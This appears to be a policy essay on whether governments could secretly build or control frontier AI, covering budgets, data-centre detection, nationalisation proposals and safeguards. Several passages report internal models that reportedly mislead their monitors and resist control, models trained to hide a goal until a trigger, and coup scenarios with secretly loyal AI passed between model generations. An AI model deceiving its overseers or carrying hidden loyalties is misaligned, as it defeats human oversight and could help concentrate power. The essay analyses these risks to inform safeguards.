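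Chinese companies do not always obey the government either. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. That dispute was with financial regulators, whom companies have less reason to fear than the security services, and the government later forced Alibaba's finance affiliate to restructure. Still, it shows that companies can sometimes delay cooperating even when they have a formal duty to do so.

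Of the three countries, Britain has the clearest arrangements for outside scrutiny. IPCO's inspectors now ask which AI tools the agencies use with their surveillance powers, including features inside ordinary commercial software. The inspectors' budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4% while their work grew. They also depend on the government to be open with them. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, which no public body had done before, and the government released them only in September 2024. China's internet regulator reviews chatbots before they reach the public, but it answers to the same leadership as the security services. Its rules also don't cover models that an agency uses privately.

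Chinese agencies have used foreign models. Reuters reported in 2024 that military-linked researchers had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama for intelligence work, and in 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The agencies need foreign models less each year. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, were four to seven months behind closed frontier models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

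GCHQ has a harder choice. It could install an open-weight model that no supplier can switch off, but the strongest ones are Chinese, and their developers might have trained in behavior that a spy agency would worry about. The best American models are more capable, but the US government could cut off Britain's access to them.

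## Could a government be running a frontier AI programme in secret?

It is very unlikely that any government has secretly built a model better than the companies' best. A weaker model would be much easier to hide, and American agencies have certainly used companies' models in secret. People who suspect a secret programme often run together four claims:

- A government has built a model that is ahead of the companies'.
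- A government has built its own general-purpose model, but it is behind the companies'.
- Agencies secretly use models that companies built.
- Companies have built models whose real ability only officials know.

A government trying to lead in frontier AI would need far more money, electricity and people than it would for what the other three claims describe, so it would also leave the most evidence.

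### What it would cost to lead

Congress funds American intelligence through two budgets. The National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and most other national-level work, received $73.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The Military Intelligence Program, which serves commanders, received $30.9 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). All more detailed budget figures are classified. The table compares the two totals with the companies' spending plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026).

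| | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending in 2026 | about 220 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | about 170 |
| Meta | up to 145 |
| The four companies together | up to 740 |
| Both American intelligence budgets | 104 |

The four companies planned to spend about seven times as much on buildings and equipment as the United States spends on all its intelligence work, including satellites and salaries. The comparison is rough because some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud services. The government could also hide spending in the much larger defence budget.

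A single site costs far less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, estimates in *Google Omaha* that Google's site in Nebraska cost $9 billion. Its chips have the computing power of 199,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit. Spread over three years, $9 billion would be about 3% of the two intelligence budgets. One agency would still struggle to pay for it, since the NSA's entire request for 2013 was $10.8 billion, according to a leaked budget.

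The American government could therefore afford to build one such site in secret. To stay ahead of the companies, which add new sites every year, it would have to keep building more.

### Power, chips and people

The training run described earlier used 100,000 chips for about five weeks. If they were H100s, the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Servers and network equipment would bring the total to about 150 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Roughly 150,000 American homes use that much power.

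For a government that wanted to lead in December 2026, the minimum would be close to the scale of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. That site had already cost $18 billion and drew about 691 megawatts, according to Epoch AI estimates that TechSpot reported.

The chips also need constant maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as reseating a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre cable, so a secret site would need technicians on every shift. It would also need researchers, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500 people.

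### What outsiders would notice

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how its researchers estimate a site's power by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite images. They also use news reports, building permits and, according to TechSpot, permits for gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as an independent check, because permits and company announcements are not enough by themselves. Some satellites can also detect the heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a huge Bitcoin-mining centre in Texas, published by the British company SatVu.

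Chip sales are another clue. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an agreement on AI, reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but about a million. That remainder is ten times as many as the training run above needs, so sales records can't rule out a secret programme. But the untraced chips probably belong to many ordinary buyers.

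The people involved are harder to hide, because any of them might reveal the programme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre depends on many people, including cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers.

Leading researchers would also disappear from public life. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin, warning that they were probably working on a bomb. There is no comparable gap in AI. The best-known researchers still change jobs in public, and companies compete openly to hire them. Silence would be weaker evidence now than in 1942, though, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret.

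### How a government could hide one

A government could avoid leaving most of these clues by renting computing power from a commercial cloud company. The building, permits and power supply would already exist, and the owner would have an innocent reason for them. Amazon has run a separate cloud for the CIA since 2014, so it has staff with the necessary clearances. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this speculative.

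A government could also build a site and let a company put its name on it. Trackers may miss data centres below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media, so officials could split a 150-megawatt programme between two sites, though this would slow it down somewhat. They could even power the sites without using the electricity grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

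Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide a data centre underground or disguise it as ordinary industry than put it underwater. Broken parts would be hard to reach on the seabed, and the capsule that Microsoft tested off Orkney drew only 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt data centre would need about 600 like it.

AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret programme. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a company could secretly use AI systems as researchers to improve AI rapidly. A few scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, and the owner can monitor everything these workers do, erase their memories and stop them from leaving. A government could use the same method. The post also suggests that the public might dismiss a whistleblower's warning as hype, and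 a commenter replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's outputs or logs.

According to the post, such secrecy is still somewhat unlikely because of the need for electricity and money and the risk of foreign spies. One commenter doubted that an isolated group would make a sudden breakthrough, and expected any such gains to come from the largest developers.

The cheapest method is to copy a company's weights, since this avoids the training run. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so about 32 chips could run one copy with memory to spare. They would draw about as much power as 50 homes, too little for a satellite to detect. But a copy can only equal the original, so to get ahead the government would have to train it further, and a large improvement would again need many chips.

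China could hide the people working on a secret programme more easily than the United States could, because officials already restrict some researchers' travel and the press can't investigate freely. The chips would be harder to hide. China makes far fewer advanced ones, so a secret programme would take a larger share of the supply, and the country's own AI companies would probably notice the shortage.

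### Two earlier secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a government can hide a very large programme. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Most workers did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and the public learned of the project that August, about three years after it began.

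The project did not stay secret from the Soviet Union, which had at least four spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Stalin already knew about the work when Truman hinted at it in July 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design.

The project also had advantages that a government would lack today. The country was at war, newspapers followed a censorship code, and officials could read workers' mail. There were no commercial satellites, and there was no private industry working on the same technology whose members would notice when colleagues and supplies went missing.

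The NSA's warrantless surveillance programme is a more recent test. President George W. Bush authorised it in October 2001, and it included intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails. The New York Times revealed it in December 2005, having held the story for about a year after officials objected. By early 2007 about 3,000 people had received clearance to know about the programme. In 2006 USA Today reported another part, the mass collection of Americans' phone records, but the government confirmed it only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

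That programme needed no new industry, because telephone companies already carried the calls and a fairly small group could arrange to copy them. Secretly using a company's AI model would be similar, since the company has already paid to build it. A government trying to build the world's best model would face something closer to the Manhattan Project, but it would also have to compete with domestic rivals for the same people.

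### The argument on forums

People who argue on AI forums that agencies are secretly ahead often cite the Manhattan Project. If the government could hide that project from a vice president, they reason, we can learn little from today's congressional hearings about what the government knows. Some add that the military would never ignore such a powerful technology, or that researchers at private companies might be working for a government project without realising it. Others point to the NSA's past lead in code-breaking.

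In *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone asked for the best evidence on either side. The commenter who replied in most detail thought it very unlikely that the government was secretly ahead, because of the chips, skilled people and money it would need. The commenter thought agencies might well have less restricted versions of the companies' models, and might be ahead in narrow military uses, though even that seemed doubtful.

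The reply is mostly right, but it exaggerates by suggesting that a government would have to spend a trillion dollars. The Omaha site cost less than a hundredth of that. The reply's historical argument is stronger. The American military had the best of most advanced technology in the 1960s, but companies now develop much of it first. Even in public-key cryptography, one of the best examples of a secret lead, GCHQ was only about four to six years ahead of academics who had no access to its work.

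The argument that officials must have noticed AI's importance is also correct, but it doesn't show that they built a model. The NSA had good reason to want the companies' models instead, and its efforts to get them are on the public record. Those efforts could in theory be a cover story, but it would be a damaging one, since the agency has put up with public court cases and lost access to a model in June 2026.

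### A state-built model that is behind

A government could hide a weaker model much more easily. Llama 3's training run, which was near the frontier in 2024, would have drawn about 25 megawatts if each chip used as much power as in the calculation above. That is well below the size that trackers can reliably find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so a secret site of this size would be one of many.

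Intelligence agencies such as GCHQ and Israel's Unit 8200 have already trained specialised models. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, lets American agencies develop their own AI in some cases. An agency might want a general model that no supplier had shaped, even if it was two years out of date. But it could usually get a better one by adapting an open-weight model. A secret model trained from scratch is therefore possible, but there is no direct public evidence that one exists.

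The US government's known AI programmes are large enough to make a secret one more realistic. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data on a shared platform for AI research. The department runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear stockpile. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Section 4(d) of NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security as well.

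In October 2025, the department announced Solstice, one of its planned machines, for a laboratory near Chicago. It is due to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are faster than H100s. In principle, that is enough to train a very capable model. Its stated purpose is scientific research, and the companies have larger sites, but it shows that the government can obtain the chips when it wants them.

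Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a roadmap for intelligence and military computing with several departments and the NSA. The roadmap should include high-security sites for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a range for testing AI in national security work. Congress still has to provide the money.

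The wording suggests that the agencies mainly want to run models. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, also describes the sites as places to "run" future systems. But a large site built for running models can often be used to train them too, and satellite images can't show which is happening.

Other parts of the memorandum are evidence against a secret government lead. Section 4(a) of the White House text tells agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. The president thought that most of those staff had worse tools than an ordinary customer. Section 5 calls for special pay to attract AI specialists and a reserve of outside experts. A small, highly secret group could still have something better, and the memorandum has a classified annex, but the public text describes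 agencies that are trying to catch up.

### Secret use of the companies' models

American agencies have already used companies' models without telling the public. The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, became known only because sources told Axios.

Government agreements with AI companies are often public. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to a White House fact sheet. The tasks the agencies use these products for are secret, and so are most details of which versions the agencies have and how they have changed them.

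An agency can have a practical advantage without a more intelligent model. A government version of a company's model may do hacking or intelligence work that the public version blocks, and the agency can use it on secret files. Someone who saw it in use could easily conclude that the government had built a better model, when a company had trained it and loosened its restrictions.

### Models that the companies haven't released

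The companies have better models than the public does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 24, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train new ones.

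The sources are anonymous but numerous. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

There is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. In August the company had disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos and said it had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

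The public has usually found out about new AI abilities within months. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that the delay is typically three to nine months. Competition also limits how long one company can stay ahead. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, Logan Graham, who leads its testing for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If the companies stop releasing their best models, the public could fall much further behind.

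AI companies' employees generally know more than officials about what frontier models can do, because officials depend largely on what the companies tell them and on voluntary tests. Officials may know more about the models' hacking abilities, since the NSA can try a model against classified networks and keep the results secret.

Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, both the companies and the NSA could underestimate what the models they test can do.

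An agency with access to one of these unreleased models would have AI far ahead of the public's without building its own. This is the most realistic way for a government to gain a secret lead, and it would require no hidden data centre or missing scientists. The agency would not be ahead of the company, which would still have the model and the people able to build the next one. It is unknown whether any agency has such access.

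## Should governments take over frontier AI development, and how openly?

The strongest argument for a state takeover is security, because no company can be sure of keeping out a top foreign intelligence service. The main objection is that few people could restrain a government with sole control of the best AI. By December 2026 the American government had gained a good deal of control over the companies without owning them, much of it out of public view. That secrecy is easier to defend for technical methods than for what the models can do or who is using them.

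### The case for a national project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-led AI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects the US government to be running some form of project by 2027 or 2028. Its first goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence would follow. He describes his main claim as a prediction, but he also defends the project as the only sane option.

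Much of his argument is about theft. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. He argues that staff would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and that data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. Without these measures, he thinks, an American company would in effect be building superintelligence for China.

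He also objects to a chief executive commanding what may be the world's most powerful weapon. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, but he thinks the AI companies' special governance structures failed their first test. He argues that competing companies would struggle to slow down together for safety, while a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run by three months if its safety tests gave ambiguous results. He thinks regulators would be too slow to make such decisions in a year when the facts changed every week.

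Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident a government project would be competent. The atomic bomb programme began badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full effort started only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects a similarly late and clumsy start for AI.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to put researchers on the military payroll, though he says it might. He thinks the companies would more likely agree, under some pressure, to form a joint venture that worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay on a personal website, calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That description fits the amount of government control he expects, but not the venture's legal form.

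The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially backed the idea in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Despite the name, the commission wanted to give AI and cloud companies long contracts and priority for supplies rather than replace them. It offered little evidence that China's government was itself racing to AGI, which is a serious gap in its argument.

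*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure such a project, asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. The public record shows that foreign spies have targeted these companies, but not that they have penetrated all of them. If they have, a national project would face the same problem from the start, because it would need to hire the same researchers.

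### Would it provoke China?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not stay passive while the United States built an AI meant to secure permanent American dominance. They picture the US government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, where many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily spot the compound, and China would have good reason to sabotage it.

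Putting the compound underground would not solve this. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Adding more chips later would be very hard, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

They also worry about how a race affects officials' judgement. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who fear losing to China might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

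They object mainly to seeking a monopoly, and less to state ownership. A superintelligence that Google built would threaten China as much as one the Pentagon built, and Google's data centres are no harder to bomb. But a company has an ordinary commercial reason to build a data centre, whereas a government that announces a Manhattan Project for AI reveals its intentions to its rivals.

Aschenbrenner proposes that democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea join the project, and that other countries get the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. He compares this offer to the treaties that give countries civilian nuclear technology in return for not building bombs. But China would have to trust the United States with a decisive military advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues think no great power would accept that. The two sides therefore disagree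 more about whether China would accept a weaker position than about AI.

### One project or several?

A government could also strengthen its control without merging the companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough note, compares a single project with several.

A merger looks good for security at first, because spies would have fewer networks to attack. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and these risks are independent:

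chance that at least one company loses its weights = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance of theft. But it would be a more valuable target, and if greater effort by foreign spies pushed its risk above 27%, the merger would have made theft more likely. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead help each company defend itself, as the NSA now offers to do.

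The effect on racing is just as uncertain. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Pooling the companies' chips could give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might respond by merging its own companies or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A government that had presented the project to voters as a race would also find it hard to stop when it was close to winning.

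Forethought points out that competition has some benefits for safety. Companies examine one another's models, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses of 2026 separately, so each company's report made the other's more believable. If the government had run the only project, it could have kept such a discovery secret indefinitely.

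Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The public would probably get less access to advanced AI, since a project without competitors has little need to sell it. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, and the project would be closer to the president. Officials could add checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

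### How a few people could seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. A president might replace officials with AI systems that put presidential orders above the law. An army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict.

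The loyalty could also be hidden. A company's chief executive might direct AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them ran military equipment. Researchers have already trained experimental models that hide a goal until a chosen moment. A hidden loyalty would be hardest to detect for inspectors with weaker AI than the company's.

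Someone could also gain power through exclusive access to the best models. Forethought imagines a few officials or executives directing millions of AI systems to design weapons, break into military networks, write propaganda and look for gaps in the constitution. They might need to control only a small part of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

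These scenarios depend on AI that beats the best human experts in several of these fields, and Forethought said in 2025 that no such AI existed. AI has since come closer to that level, most clearly in hacking. But armies still consist mainly of people, so the robot scenario remains distant. Anyone plotting a coup would also have to trust the AI not to take power for itself.

The danger exists under private ownership too, and Aschenbrenner uses it to argue for government control. He writes that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so he would put the AI under the institutions that already control the army. This works only if those institutions can still resist the person in charge. At present, a president who wants to misuse AI has to get it from companies that can object in court, as Anthropic did. A national project would put the models, the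 armed forces and the power to classify information under one person.

### Buying the companies, or seizing them

Public ownership became a serious political proposal in 2026, mostly because people wanted a share of the money. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake for months. By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

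A 5% stake in a company valued at $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. It would give the government few votes but a strong interest in the share price. Officials deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model would know that a delay could cost the Treasury billions. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, said that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". He was criticising companies that help write their own rules, but the point applies equally to a government that owns shares.

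Critics on the right oppose any public stake. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, warned in June that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods succeed. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which could share out the money but would not stop a foreign service from stealing a model.

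Some writers on the left want to go much further than Sanders. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the public should use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them, because their owners control a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes nationalization depend on how investors treat the companies. It argues that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to the market.

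American law makes it very difficult to confiscate an AI company. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act mainly lets officials require companies to fill the government's orders first. Even if the government lawfully bought a company, the researchers could resign.

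Canada has bought a stake in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. The government announced the investment, of up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars, on October 29, 2026. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, presents it as a step towards digital sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign technology. Cohere is much smaller than the leading American developers, so the deal is a better example of a country securing a supplier than of a state taking charge of the most dangerous models.

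### Control without ownership

Thierer uses "soft" nationalisation to mean public stakes and profit-sharing. Other writers on AI policy use the term for a less visible process in which the state gains control through contracts, staff vetting and testing while private shareholders still own the company. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* takes a similar view and predicts that AI companies will become defence contractors much faster than an earlier industry, which took about 50 years.

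The events of 2026 fit this view well. Within a few months, the administration blacklisted one company, imposed export controls on its best model and set up classified testing. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes a government-managed launch of an OpenAI model in June and reports that executives who had backed deregulation were now asking for formal rules. They considered the improvised system worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Axios reports that Amazon took its concerns about an Anthropic model to the treasury secretary because he already knew about the model from plans for banks to use it.

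Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the blacklisting a power play aimed at destroying Anthropic. The company survived, and parts of the government kept using its models. This shows that officials can do a company great harm, but their control is incomplete because they still need its products.

| Forecast or claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alarming AI abilities will draw in the security agencies by 2026 or 2027 (Aschenbrenner) | Correct. Mythos's hacking ability did this in April 2026 |
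| Washington will lead a project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Not yet, but the deadline hasn't passed |
| The companies will merge and Congress will provide trillions (Aschenbrenner) | No sign. The companies compete and pay for their own data centres |
| Rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested. No such attack is publicly known |
| A single Western project is not inevitable (Forethought) | Correct so far |
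| Control will grow through contracts, vetting and testing | Largely correct, though vetting of company staff is still mostly a proposal |

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing to the commission's programme. The 2025 order that created it compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is scientific research, not a race to AGI.

Aschenbrenner would answer that governments do very little until they suddenly do a great deal. He cites early 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. The improvised controls of 2026 could be the start of the government project he predicts, or enough to make one unnecessary. It is too early to tell which, because officials would probably take the same first steps in either case.

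### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting some of this control into law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays politicians as responding too slowly to AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes required risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

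The companies would remain private under this plan, but the state could forbid a release, which nobody can do under Executive Order 14409. Amodei would also let the state intervene earlier, during training. That would partly address Aschenbrenner's complaint that competing companies can't slow down together, and the companies wouldn't have to merge.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping the rules in its own favour. Large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated approval process, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. It would be hardest for an outsider trying to train its first frontier model.

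Sacks had already made this charge against Anthropic more than a year earlier, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), which points out that he and several colleagues came from wealthy technology circles themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated it in August. He has also opposed restricting access to the best American models because he thinks it would weaken the country against China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Amodei could benefit from a rule and still be right that it is needed, so it is more useful to ask who would have to obey it. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models would exempt most start-ups.

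Ackerman makes the opposite criticism of Anthropic. He says a bill that the company supported in the autumn would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He is right that this power would be narrow, but it is unfair to treat the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, because other laws still cover smaller disasters.

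A more serious worry than capture is that officials with the power to block training could use it against companies they dislike. A judge found in 2026 that the administration had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under Amodei's plan, a hostile official could stop Anthropic's next model and cite a risk that outsiders couldn't check. To make such abuse harder, the law would need to require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

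Polls show more worry about AI than support for any particular owner. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought progress was too slow. This is awkward for supporters of a national race to AGI, which would aim to speed up development. But the poll doesn't show that people would trust the government to run AI.

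### What secrecy protects

A government programme could hide its existence, what its models can do, or the methods and weights behind them. The case for hiding the methods and weights is strong, because anyone who obtained them could use them to attack systems that nobody had yet repaired.

Officials have weaker reasons to hide what a model can do. They might fear that news of a breakthrough would make China speed up or cause panic at home. But a hidden programme, if discovered, could frighten a rival more than an open one, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues favour transparent data centres. The NSA's vague warning about encryption in December 2026 suggests that partial disclosure can also cause alarm. Complete silence might have kept people calm, but few organisations would have hurried to replace their encryption.

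### What secrecy costs

Secret work is checked less because outside researchers can't repeat the tests. A closed team may have only a handful of safety specialists, who share the same boss and deadline. This matters more as models improve, because some internal models reportedly mislead the people monitoring them. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy makes a loss of control and a seizure of power more likely.

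Legislatures also have trouble overseeing what they can't discuss. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The briefing technically gave Congress notice, but Rockefeller could do almost nothing with the information because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he therefore felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter.

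The most serious harm would come from secretly applying the strongest models to surveillance data. Reading a whole country's messages used to require millions of people, many of whom might have objected or talked to a journalist. With AI, a small team could do it and could look for the weaknesses of the judges, legislators and reporters who are supposed to watch that team. FBI agents used much cruder tools when they improperly searched Section 702 data for information about members of Congress and journalists. No public evidence shows that an agency has used a frontier model in this way, but under full secrecy the public would have no way to find out.

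### Safeguards short of full openness

**Cleared evaluators.** Outside experts with security clearances could test secret models and report to Congress, but the agency they were inspecting might control their clearances. They would be more independent if someone outside the agency appointed them for fixed terms and the law guaranteed their access. This arrangement would still exclude most foreign experts.

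In a footnote, Aschenbrenner advises against hiding the project from Congress the way officials hid the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's main officials. Rockefeller's experience shows that briefing legislators is not enough unless they can bring cleared technical staff and lawyers. They also need to hear about a programme early, while they can still refuse to fund it.

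An employee who sees an illegal order can already report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee, though President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general have made the first route less reassuring. A programme that replaces its staff with AI has fewer potential whistleblowers, and Forethought warns that a small group could develop weapons this way. One remedy would be to require permanent logs of the AI workers' actions and let several people outside the chain of command read them.

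Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends having auditors check the models, their training data and the training code for hidden loyalties. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, so this safeguard also needs protection against the project's own leaders.

The harder problem is deciding what is unlawful. A model that accepts whatever government lawyers approve will rarely refuse, but if it makes its own judgement, the Pentagon will see this as the kind of private veto it objected to in Anthropic's contract. A short list of clear cases for refusal, such as helping to cancel an election or to hide a loyalty in another model, would cause less conflict, because even "any lawful use" would not entitle officials to that help.

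Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from more than one company and to ensure that nobody can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. NSPM-11 requires agencies to use several vendors, which also makes it harder to give every system the same hidden loyalty. This requirement would help much less if the vendors all built their products on the same model.

A government could publish what its models can do, how it tested them and which agencies use them, but keep the attacks and weights secret. Britain's AI Security Institute did something like this with Mythos. Encryption is harder because naming a weakened method would tell attackers where to look, but the owners of systems that rely on it can't judge how urgently to replace it unless they are told. Officials could privately warn the owners of the most important systems, then name the method publicly on a fixed date, whether or not everyone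 had finished replacing it.
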